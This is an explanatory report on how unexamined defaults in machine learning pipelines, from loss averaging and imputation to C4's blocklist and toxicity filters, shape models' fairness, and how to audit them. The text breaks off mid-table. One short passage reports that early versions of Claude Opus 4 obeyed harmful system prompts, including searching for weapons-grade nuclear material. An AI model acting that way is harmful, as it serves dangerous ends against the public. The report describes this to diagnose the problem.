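# Unintended Values in Machine Learning Tools: How Defaults, Libraries and Pipelines Shape Models, and How to Audit Them

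## How default settings come to carry values

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of relying on rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a large set of numbers called weights that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a question, into an output. Developers usually give a model a stated objective, which is what they say they are training it to do. Producing the model also involves many smaller settings, most of which come already filled in. A default is the value a tool uses when its user specifies none. The word covers numbers written into a library (a package of code that many projects share), as well as files and components that come with someone else's dataset or model.

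### From raw data to a test score

A pipeline is the chain of software that runs from raw data through training and serving to evaluation. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, it starts with a program that copies pages from the web. Filtering software discards pages that look like junk, duplicates or offensive material. A tokenizer then cuts the remaining text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model takes in and produces. A data loader shuffles the examples, groups them into batches and feeds them to the model.

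During training, the model predicts each next token, and a loss function measures its error as a single number, the loss. Software then computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of change in the loss as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Many language models then go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader (code or another model) gives each whole answer a score, called the reward. This training makes high-reward answers more likely. Serving software runs the finished model for users, and an evaluation harness tests it on benchmark questions and totals its score.

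Most defaults along this chain are harmless, like the name of the folder for log files. A default carries a value, meaning a priority among people or kinds of conduct, when it determines whose errors count, what content is kept or which behavior is rewarded, and nobody considered the question. For example, developers commonly average the loss over all training examples. If one group supplies a twentieth of the examples, its errors get about a twentieth of the weight. There may be good reasons to want that, but a developer who accepts the average because the library supplies it has chosen how much each group's errors count without noticing the choice.

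The same goes for the blocklist behind C4, a large collection of web text, where a single listed word disqualifies a page, and for the averaging rule in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which can penalize long wrong answers less than short ones. It also applies to the settings used when a model is served. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) put the same harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights and found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, could change whether it refused. Evaluation has defaults too. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that design and evaluation choices can give one model very different fairness scores, so somebody could pick the most flattering one.

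### Equal scores, different models

Suppose a bank tests two configurations of a lending model on 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B.

| Configuration | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 90% |
| 2 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 90% |

Both configurations make 100 mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.8 times group A's rate plus 0.2 times group B's, so different pairs of group rates can produce the same 10% overall. A one-point drop in group A's error rate offsets a four-point rise in group B's. If the software ships with configuration 2 and the bank looks only at the aggregate score (one number averaged over all test cases), the default determines the disparity between the groups, and nobody at the bank has any reason to notice it.

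*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this situation in general terms. Many different predictors may have close to the lowest possible average loss on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. A pipeline that checks only this loss cannot tell them apart, so the one it returns depends on incidental choices, such as the starting weights or the schedule of step sizes. These predictors may behave quite differently once the data change. D'Amour and colleagues call such a pipeline underspecified. Related research uses the term model multiplicity. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines two models as exhibiting multiplicity when they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance on every performance measure, but by more than a chosen tolerance on some other property,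 such as fairness.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. The standard model has a transmission rate β and a number of days D for which an infected person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. The growth rate is 0.1 a day both when β = 0.2 and D = 10 and when β = 0.6 and D = 2, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15% in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting software began its search, which is the sort of setting people leave at its default.

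The same thing happens in large models, though the mathematics is less tidy. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number software uses to generate its random choices. On the standard test, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On pixelated copies of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's standard score did little to predict how well it would do. The researchers also trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy (trained it further on a narrower task) 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. For many occupations, the researchers then measured whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as more similar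 to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between the gap in those ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the version.

The result for skin-condition classifiers is weaker. Across ten identically trained models, accuracy by skin type varied more than overall accuracy did, but sampling noise could explain most of that. The exception was one skin type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

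Better models reduce the problem somewhat but do not eliminate it. In clinical prediction, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally good models can give the same patient conflicting predictions, and that adding capacity reduced these conflicts where it raised accuracy. But when D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with a much stronger classifier, its accuracy still varied five times as much on photographs taken in unfamiliar settings as on comparable ordinary ones.

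These experiments mostly varied the random seed, which says little about values because nobody gains systematically from a seed of 42 over 43. They show how much models can differ while getting similar test scores. There is less evidence on whether a particular setting shifts models in a consistent direction. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) searched the hyperparameters (settings that a developer fixes before training) of five common algorithms on six fairness-sensitive tasks. For some of the algorithms, though not all, certain hyperparameters affected fairness consistently across tasks.

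A change in behavior should also be attributed to a default only if it exceeds the variation between seeds. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), which documents a small Turkish language model, reports three training runs with identical data and an identical recipe that failed one behavior test 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. If someone changes a setting, retrains once and sees failures fall from 18 to 9, that drop is weak evidence that the setting caused the improvement.

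Not every flaw in a model comes from a default. Doctors sometimes use surgical ink to mark moles they consider cancerous, and D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink. In data like this, the ink really does predict cancer, so the most accurate model will use it under any settings. They call this a structural failure. Retraining helps distinguish it from underspecification, because a structural defect recurs in run after run, while an underspecified pipeline produces models with different defects.

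When several models perform similarly well, their owner can choose one with another desirable property without losing performance. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes this as the main benefit of multiplicity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that developers have little reason to expect fairness or robustness unless they explicitly target it. In practice, a fairer model sometimes performs worse. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes what followed a 2020 agreement to investigate the lending company Upstart for racial discrimination. Investigators trained many models on different subsets of the input features and found one that was less discriminatory but had lower predictive performance. By the time they finished, Upstart had already updated its model.

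### Four routes into a model

A setting that nobody considered can reach a model through a library default, a borrowed component, a bug, or a step that was skipped without warning.

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Neighboring variants tend to occur together, so researchers keep one representative from each cluster, and PLINK, a popular genetics program, has a default rule for picking it. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure from mostly British data, one with PLINK's rule and the rest with representatives drawn at random. PLINK's rule did slightly better than the random picks on British test data, but no better on people whom the study classed as non-British. Across all the scores, performance on the British data was only weakly correlated with performance on the non-British group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

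Few teams train a model like BERT from scratch. Most download a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and fine-tune it. In the BERT experiment, reliance on gender stereotypes differed systematically between the five original training runs, and the difference persisted through 20 rounds of fine-tuning on each. A team that downloads one checkpoint inherits its degree of reliance on stereotypes and has no second checkpoint to compare it with.

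A bug makes a pipeline do something its builders didn't intend. *ufakzeka-1* reports that, while developing its Turkish model, the team added training examples that used the exact questions from one of its own tests. The score rose, but the test no longer measured anything, and none of the metrics revealed the problem. The team found it by reading transcripts, in which one answer matched training text word for word. Until someone reads the transcripts, a team that chooses models by such a score is selecting for memorization.

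Skipped steps are the hardest to notice, because training still runs when a dataset is missing. Anthropic describes one in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Early versions of the model often obeyed harmful system prompts, the top-level instructions a developer supplies at the start of an interaction. One version, told to act as a dark-web shopping assistant, searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. Staff investigating the behavior discovered that they had "mistakenly omitted" the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Anthropic did not think this was the only cause, and fixing the behavior took several kinds of changes.

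The same document describes a case that combines the two routes. About 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment entered the training data without the system prompts that explained their fictional setting. An early version of the model then sometimes behaved as though the fiction were real, and mentioned a made-up chicken company that had supposedly taken part in its training.

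Missing data of this kind can have a more consistent effect than the choice of seed. When the Turkish model's builders added whole classes of missing examples, refusals on one test rose from 34 to 64 out of 64, and gains like this held across seeds.

How hard a fault is to find depends partly on how it arose. Documentation usually lists library defaults, while nothing lists a step that never ran. People also struggle to trace harms to their causes. Black and colleagues gave a lecture on the pipeline to 37 graduate students, who had all taken at least one machine learning course, and gave them half an hour to explain a known harm. One team said a child-welfare tool had harmed Black communities because it had only three racial categories, with no plausible mechanism linking the two. A short classroom exercise is not a real investigation, but the researchers say the result fits what they see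 among practitioners.

### Three kinds of bias, and why defaults survive

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) defines a system as biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favor of others, and it classifies bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who build the system. Technical bias comes from technical constraints and decisions. For example, an airline booking screen can show only a limited number of flights, so the ranking rule steers customers toward the flights on the first page. Emergent bias appears in use, when a system encounters people or circumstances its designers did not plan for.

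Defaults mostly fall under technical bias. Sebastian Schelter and Julia Stoyanovich, writing in the IEEE Computer Society's *Bulletin of the Technical Committee on Data Engineering* (2020), found sources of it in preprocessing, model development and deployment. But one setting can fall into several categories. A blocklist may reflect its compilers' prejudices about language, and PLINK's rule becomes a source of emergent bias only when a clinic applies a British score to other patients. The word "systematically" is also useful because it excludes the random seed.

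Keeping a default is often sensible. Changing it takes time and perhaps another training run, a setting in a respected library looks like advice from someone who tested it, and results obtained with the usual settings are easier to compare with earlier ones. Often nobody on the project knows that the setting exists. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) also point to how software is written. Programmers prize code that works anywhere, and libraries such as scikit-learn and PyTorch encourage people to use the same method for loan defaults, hiring and criminal risk. Whoever set the defaults could not have had all of those uses in mind.

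Researchers who study fairness can also leave defaults unchanged. *FairPrep* (2019) found that researchers in an influential comparison of methods for making models fairer had tuned those methods but not the baseline algorithms underneath them. A baseline with default parameters may fit its data poorly, so such a comparison can rest on a model that nobody would want to deploy. This is only one study, and there is little direct evidence on how often developers keep defaults.

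### Whether an accident can be a value

Some philosophers of technology hold that a thing embodies a value only if its designers built it to serve that value and it does so. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but killing is not one of its values because nobody designed it for that. By this standard, an averaging rule that nobody thought about embodies no values, and saying that it does attributes to engineers a preference they never held.

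Intention is a poor guide to what a system does, although the skeptic is right that blame depends on what people intended and could have known. If two lenders use identical configuration files, one chosen after months of argument and the other copied, applicants will get the same decisions from both. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1986) makes this point about buildings, buses and sidewalks that shut disabled people out of public life. Winner attributed those designs more to "long-standing neglect" than to anyone's active intention, but held that justice still required a remedy.

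Winner's other example is a tomato harvester so expensive that only large farms could use it, which meant it favored some people over others before anyone switched it on. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. As far as Winner knew, nobody alleged a plot.

This reply covers only defaults whose effects go in the same direction wherever people use them. A random difference between two training runs need not reflect a value. But a developer who has seen the group error rates and still ships configuration 2 can no longer call the effect accidental.

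## Listing a pipeline's settings and finding which ones matter

An audit of a pipeline begins with a list of every setting in use, including those that nobody chose. The project's code shows only the settings somebody typed. In scikit-learn, for example, one line of code can create a random forest, a common model for tabular data, but *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* counts 18 parameters for that model. A safer way to make the list is to have the program print every value it is using after it has loaded everything.

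The list should also cover settings that came with other people's work, including a downloaded model's configuration files, word lists, and the thresholds at which a borrowed classifier discards a document. Library versions belong on the list because an update can change a default while the project's code stays the same. Version 0.22 of scikit-learn, for example, changed the default solver (the procedure that finds the model's weights) for logistic regression. Hardware and numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each number) also belong on the list, since both affect rounding.

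The entries below describe an invented bank that scores loan applications and uses a downloaded language model to sort the letters applicants attach.

| Setting | Value | Origin | Who chose it | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank employment field | Filled with the most common answer | Script copied from an older project | Nobody on this project | Applicants who leave it blank more often |
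| Approval cutoff | 0.5 | Library default | Nobody | Each group's approval rate |
| Split into training and test data | Random, groups not balanced | Library default | Nobody | How many people from small groups the test includes |
| Temperature | 0.7 | Configuration file downloaded with the model | The model's publisher | Whether one letter gets the same label twice |
| Words that mark a letter as abusive | 400-word list | Public code repository | Unknown | Whose letters staff never read |
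| Junk-text threshold | Discard below 0.3 | Example in the classifier's documentation | The classifier's developers | Letters in nonstandard English |
| Library versions | Newest on installation day | Installer | Nobody | Any default that changed between versions |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit | Serving software | The hosting company | Letters close to the boundary between two labels |

Working out who chose each value takes the longest. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, distinguish choices that developers weigh against alternatives from choices they make out of habit, such as taking the logarithm of income because it's common practice. Some choices don't look like choices, such as moving a cutoff after launch because the budget covers only a tenth of applicants. Black and colleagues, whose students struggled to trace harms to their causes, propose "pipeline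 cards" to help developers work through these decisions.

A dataset's entry also needs more than its name. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 experiments from 142 papers on fairness. In half of the 262 that involved a prediction task, a reader could not tell, or could only guess, which features the model used. Ten of the 22 papers that used a popular German credit dataset reported taking each person's sex from a column that does not contain it. Writing that step down lets somebody else catch the mistake, though it doesn't prevent it.

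### Searching for settings that change fairness

A finished inventory may run to hundreds of rows, most of them harmless. With a small model, the direct way to sort them is to change settings, retrain and measure. Parfait-ML, the tool that *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* introduced, automates this for hyperparameters. One of its two measures of bias is the equal opportunity difference:

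EOD = |TPR₁ − TPR₂|

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a favorable true outcome for whom the model predicts that outcome. If a model approves 90% of creditworthy men and 80% of creditworthy women, the EOD is 10 percentage points.

Parfait-ML first trains a model with the default settings and records its accuracy and bias. It then repeatedly picks a configuration it has kept, favoring recent ones, changes one hyperparameter and retrains. It searches for both the fairest and the most biased models at each level of accuracy, and ignores any whose accuracy falls more than a point below the default's. After four hours it groups the remaining models by accuracy and bias, and fits a short decision tree to find which hyperparameters separate the groups.

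The researchers ran this ten times for each of five algorithms (logistic regression, random forests, support vector machines, decision trees and discriminant analysis). The six tasks used four datasets, on income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing, and compared people by sex, race or age. They also tried choosing configurations purely at random, which did about as well except with decision trees. Steering the search toward parts of the library's code that it had not yet run made no clear difference. They suspect this is because the bias comes from poor choices of settings, not mistakes in the code.

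The effects were sometimes large. For logistic regression on the income data, the EOD between men and women ranged from 0.1 to 23 points among models within one point of the best accuracy, but for discriminant analysis on the reoffending data, it never exceeded one point. Some defaults were reasonable choices. The default random forest had an EOD of 5.4 points between the sexes on the income data, while the search found values from 4.8 to 32.3.

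Random forests gave the most consistent results across tasks. A random forest combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions into groups called leaves, and predicts the most common outcome among the training examples in each leaf. The hyperparameter max_features limits the number of features available for each question, and min_weight_fraction_leaf sets the smallest share of the training data a leaf may hold. Of the 180 explanatory trees, 170 included max_features and 160 included min_weight_fraction_leaf, and both appeared in all four datasets. Forests with tighter limits on features tended to be more biased, as earlier research had found. Leaf size probably matters because a small group may have too few members to form its own leaf, so its members end up in leaves where other people's outcomes determine the prediction.

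For logistic regression, the choice of solver appeared in 175 of the 180 trees, so a silent change to that default is worth noticing. For support vector machines, the researchers found no setting that systematically influenced fairness.

Some of the lowest bias figures may be misleading. On the German credit data, the fairest support vector machines and decision trees had an EOD of zero and an accuracy of 70.4% in every run. About 70% of the people in that dataset have good credit, so a model that approved everybody would get roughly the same results, but it would be useless for deciding who should get credit. The study also covers only one version of one library, so its list of suspect settings is a starting point and may not hold for other versions or libraries.

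### Running every combination

Parfait-ML doesn't change the input data, so it doesn't test preprocessing choices. Multiverse analysis can cover the whole pipeline. An analyst runs every reasonable combination of settings and reports the full range of results. Psychologists introduced the method after many findings in their field failed to replicate.

*One Model Many Scores* applies it to a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. The researchers varied nine decisions:

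- whether to hide race, sex, both or neither from the model (4 options)
- which racial groups to drop from the training data (5)
- whether to rescale numbers (2)
- how to group ages (4) and incomes (4)
- how to turn categories into numbers (2)
- which type of model to train (4)
- how to split the training data from the test data (4)
- where to put the cutoff (3)

Multiplied together, these give 61,440 pipelines, and the researchers ran all of them. They measured fairness with the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in true positive rates and the other in false positive rates. With more than two racial groups, they took the widest gap between any pair. Scores ranged from 0 (no gap) to 1, the full possible range. Overall performance correlated only weakly with fairness, at about 0.15.

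To see which decisions mattered, the researchers used functional ANOVA, a method that divides the variation in results among individual settings and combinations of settings. How they split the data accounted for 37.5% of the variation, the cutoff for 8.1%, and the combination of the two for another 31.3%. Nothing else reached 1%, and hiding race from the model, which the law sometimes requires, was not in the top ten on its own. The combination of split and cutoff could reverse a conclusion, since selecting only the most extreme tenth of scores produced the least fair models under one way of splitting the data but, on average, the fairest under the other three.

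Part of this spread probably comes from tiny groups. The smallest racial category made up about one person in 10,000. If only one insured member of a group lands in the test data, that group's true positive rate must be either 0 or 1, and the widest gap between any two groups will often be very large. The split also determines who is in the test data, so some of its apparent importance may come from measuring different people rather than from changes in the model. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, but this doesn't remove the problem because the groups were tiny every time.

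Functional ANOVA can also misrank settings, because it fits a random forest to the results and then analyzes the forest's predictions, not the results themselves. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, built a small test case with a known answer. Switching setting A or setting B always changes accuracy by five points, but the direction depends on the other setting, so the average effect of each is zero. Switching setting C always changes accuracy by four points. Functional ANOVA and ordinary regression both ranked C first, even though its effect is smaller. A forest gets the order right only if every tree is trained on all the data and can choose among all the features. The forests in this test used the auditing software's default configurations, which did not meet these conditions and so distorted the audit.

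The alternative that Rewolinski and colleagues propose, called DECIDE, compares pipelines that are identical except for one setting. In its basic form, the importance of setting i is

importance(i) = average over b of Var_j[f(j, b)]

where f(j, b) is the result with option j for that setting and the combination b for all the others. In the test case, A and B score 0.000625 and C scores 0.0004, which is the right order. An analyst who cares about rare disasters can replace the variance with the range and the average with the maximum. In a simulation of 4,096 pipelines, one setting cut accuracy by 30 points in only 32 of them. It came last of twelve settings by average importance and first by worst case.

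This doesn't overturn the insurance results. Rewolinski and colleagues did not reanalyze them, and on two well-known social science examples, DECIDE and functional ANOVA ranked the settings in the same order, as long as both methods counted combinations of settings.

### Filling in missing values

The handling of missing data is a small example of how a single setting in the inventory can do harm. Many pipelines fill a blank with the most common value in its column. In *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Schelter and Stoyanovich call this a common choice in scikit-learn and imagine a patient form on which women are more likely than men to leave the gender question blank.

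Suppose 500 men and 500 women fill in the form, and 50 of the men and 150 of the women skip the question. The answers show 450 men and 350 women, so the software marks all 200 blanks as male. The data now list 350 people as women and 650 as men, but 150 of those 650 are women.

That also spoils any later test for fairness. If the finished model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, the true disparity is 10 points. But among the 650 people marked as male there are 50 errors about men and 30 about women, a rate of 12.3%, so the measured disparity is only 7.7 points. (This assumes that the model does equally well on women who answered and women who didn't.)

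Non-binary patients, who had no box to tick, are also recorded as men. Some fields should stay blank, such as the home address of a homeless person. Schelter and Stoyanovich describe a library called mlinspect that tracks each group's share of the data through every preprocessing step. In the example above, it would show the share of men rising from 56% of those who answered to 65% of all patients.

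For numbers such as income, a common filler is the average. If a share p of a group's values is missing at random, the group has mean m and variance v, and the software fills each blank with c, the average squared error per member of the group is

p × [v + (m − c)²]

*Fairness without Imputation* (2021) proves a related result, tracing discrimination to differences between groups in how much data is missing, in their averages and in how much their values vary. An overall average tends to be closest to the largest group's average, so using it to fill in missing values often gives smaller groups worse guesses.

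Filling each blank with the average for that person's own group can make errors less equal between groups than filling it with the overall average. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) shows this for many patterns of missing data. For example, if doctors order a blood test for one group only when a patient is very ill, the recorded results for that group come from its sickest members, and their average is a bad guess for everyone else in it.

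Another option is to delete every row that contains a blank, which many statistics packages do by default. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) called ignoring missing values "a rather ugly practice for fairness" and favored filling them in. But Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, removed values from three datasets and found that deletion gave the fairest models on average. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2019 paper weighed fairness against performance, while Bhatti and colleagues ranked methods by fairness. They also found that the effect of each method often depended on the algorithm used afterward. No default is safe to recommend, so a team has to test the options with the model it intends to use.

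### Picking a flattering score

When several settings are defensible, people can choose the ones that make their model look best. In the insurance study, Simson and colleagues took their finished models and varied only how they evaluated them. They could compare every racial group separately or compare white people with everyone else, keep or leave out the groups dropped from training, and test on everybody or on one of six subsets, such as citizens only or residents of San Francisco. These choices give 28 ways to score the same model. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the full test and 0, the best possible score, on a more favorable one.

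Merging groups, for example, can easily hide most of a gap in error rates. Suppose a model makes errors for 40% of the people in a group of 100 and 10% of everybody else, including white people. The group's error rate is 30 points above the white rate. If the analyst combines the group with 900 other non-white people, the combined error rate is 13%, which is 3 points above the white rate.

Simson and colleagues call the deliberate version "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The same problem can arise without dishonesty. In a survey of fairness papers, they found nine that used the same bank marketing dataset but prepared it in seven different ways. When they trained 13 models on each version, the performance rankings were similar across versions (an average rank correlation of 0.75), but the fairness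 rankings were almost unrelated (0.04). Some of that difference is legitimate, because the versions did not all protect the same attribute, and a model can be fair by age but unfair by marital status. But an author who reports only one version doesn't show readers that the ranking might change.

Reporting the whole range of scores addresses much of this problem. The analyst lists the reasonable options before looking at any results, runs them all and publishes every score, marking the one that corresponds to the intended use. A perfect 0 is much less impressive beside 27 other scores that run up to 0.9. A regulator or customer can ask for the same table. Simson and colleagues warn against using the analysis to find and adopt the combination with the best fairness score, which would itself be fairness hacking.

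Someone still has to decide which options are reasonable. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) notes that even an elaborate multiverse analysis rests on subjective decisions, and cites a critic who accused one such analysis of overstating uncertainty by including mostly inferior combinations. An analyst could also deliberately add unreasonable settings to make an embarrassing score look like one among many. The insurance study includes evaluations that leave out minority groups, a practice its own researchers strongly discourage, so the range from reasonable settings is probably narrower than the published one.

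Developers can involve others in drawing the boundaries. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a study that asked laypeople how to design a pipeline. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and were particularly good at keeping small groups in the data.

### Why large models need another approach

All of this depends on models that take little compute to train. A four-hour Parfait-ML search on the income data produced about 600 usable random forests. Sampling helps when there are too many combinations to run. Simson and colleagues found that a random 1% of their pipelines, about 600 runs, gave almost the same importance scores as all 61,440 (a correlation of 0.996). The sample was reliable only for the few settings that mattered a lot. Its ranking of all the effects, most of them minor, had a correlation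 of only 0.53 with the full ranking.

Six hundred runs is still too many for a large language model, since a single training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of settings. Twenty settings with two options each make more than a million combinations, and 1% of that is over 10,000 runs. Changing one setting at a time needs only 20 runs plus a baseline, or 63 runs with three seeds for each, but it misses interactions like the one between data split and cutoff. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that running every combination may be infeasible when each run is expensive. They suggest estimating the settings' importance from a carefully designed subset of combinations, but leave that to future work.

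Teams can screen settings on a smaller version of the model, though the ranking may change with size. Settings that apply after training take much less compute to vary because the weights stay fixed. An auditor can score one saved model under many evaluation settings, as in the 26-configuration benchmark grid in the section on evaluation harnesses. For the remaining training settings, auditors need the narrower tests described in the section on testing the infrastructure, which don't require rerunning the pipeline.

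## Text filters: whose writing is removed before training

Most large language models learn from web pages, and most collections of web pages start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software removes much of the archive before training. C4, the collection whose blocklist came up earlier, shrank from 1.1 billion English pages to 365 million. Most of the evidence on filters comes from counting what they removed, which anyone with the data can do without retraining a model.

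A typical pipeline extracts the text, identifies its language, and then applies some mix of blocklists, toxicity classifiers and quality filters. It usually removes duplicates too, which the next section covers.

### Extracting text and identifying its language

A web page is HTML code that mixes the article with menus, ads and cookie notices, and an extractor estimates which parts are the main text. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran the same crawl through three popular extractors (resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText, the last two with default settings), then applied the same filters to each result. The pages that passed the filters differed by extractor.

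Extractors can also filter by language unintentionally. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) notes that jusText drops pages that lack stopwords, very common words such as "the" and "of". It could therefore drop a page in a creole, or in a variety of English with unusual spelling, before the pipeline's explicit filtering steps.

Benchmark scores give developers little reason to look into this. In *Blu-WERP*'s comparison, average scores ranged from 44.0% to 44.7% across the three extractors. Only Common Crawl's ready-made text did clearly worse, at 40.6%. *AICC* (2025) raised scores by 1.08 points by using a small language model as the extractor, with all later filtering unchanged.

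Next, a language identifier estimates the probability that a page is in English. C4's builders kept only pages that langdetect rated at 0.99 or higher. A threshold this high helps keep other languages out but also removes some real English, most likely the kind that least resembles the tool's training examples. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested a different identifier on African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many, though not all, African Americans use. On average, the identifier gave AAL texts lower scores than texts in White Mainstream English (WME), the variety found in most of Wikipedia.

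Nobody has measured how much English C4 lost this way. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 51.3% of the surviving pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. But many websites rent servers abroad, and some countries produce far more web pages than others, so the language filter may explain only a little of the gap.

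### From photo searches to C4

A blocklist is the simplest filter. C4's blocklist came from Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock-photo company wrote to clean up its search suggestions and recommendations. The company chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It admitted that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures.

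When a word list wrongly blocks a search suggestion, it does almost no harm, because people can still type the word themselves. C4's builders used the same list to filter training data for a language model, removing any page that contained even one listed word. The list includes "sex", which appears in much medical and legal writing.

This rule is also harder on long pages. If each word has a probability q of being on the list, independently of the others, a page of n words survives with probability

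(1 − q)ⁿ

If each word has a one in 10,000 chance of being on the blocklist, a 400-word page has a 96% chance of passing the filter and a 4,000-word page has a 67% chance. C4's totals fit this pattern. The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages averaged about 430.

Dodge and colleagues studied what the list had removed. They sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic and found that only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identities they checked, sexual orientations had the strongest association with removal. In a small sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. (Most of the sample, then, was the kind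 of material the list was meant to catch.)

Dodge and colleagues also used an existing classifier, built from 60 million tweets and US census data, to estimate each text's dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. They recommended against using blocklists on web data.

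Deas and colleagues later repeated the count with the same classifier and got a similar result. C4 had 447,032 AAL pages without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Neither count included a check of the classifier, so they also asked three AAL speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics to read a sample of the pages. The readers found AAL features in 45% of the pages that the classifier gave a 50–60% probability of being AAL, but in only 23% of those it gave a probability of 90% or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

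Nobody knows what share of real AAL the blocklist removes, and the 42% figure could be too high or too low. It is more certain that filtering makes AAL rarer. A separate program detects 17 grammatical features, such as the "be" in "he be driving", and all 17 were rarer after filtering.

However, dropping the blocklist would have raised the share of AAL pages in C4 only from 0.07% to 0.11%. Most of the shortage comes from the web pages that Common Crawl collects or from other filters.

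The list also misses much inappropriate text. The readers judged 28.9% of the AAL pages still in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate. Many of these pages contained listed words with altered spellings or asterisks. The figure is rough because the readers barely agreed with one another. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.19, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Shutterstock's list has a successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, whose compiler says the original is no longer maintained. It merges word lists from around the web into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, so a developer who installs it as a default relies on the judgment of many people they don't know. Native speakers still need to review the list.

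### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labeled, then estimates the probability that a new text is toxic. In principle, it can distinguish a medical page from a pornographic one. A developer still has to choose the probability above which a text is discarded.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and searched them for the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions. They set the cutoff for two of the classifiers at 0.8, in line with earlier research, according to their 2025 preprint of the study. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each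 filter removed. "Post-colonial" is the researchers' term and includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's classifier (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
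| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia (quality) | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText (quality) | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

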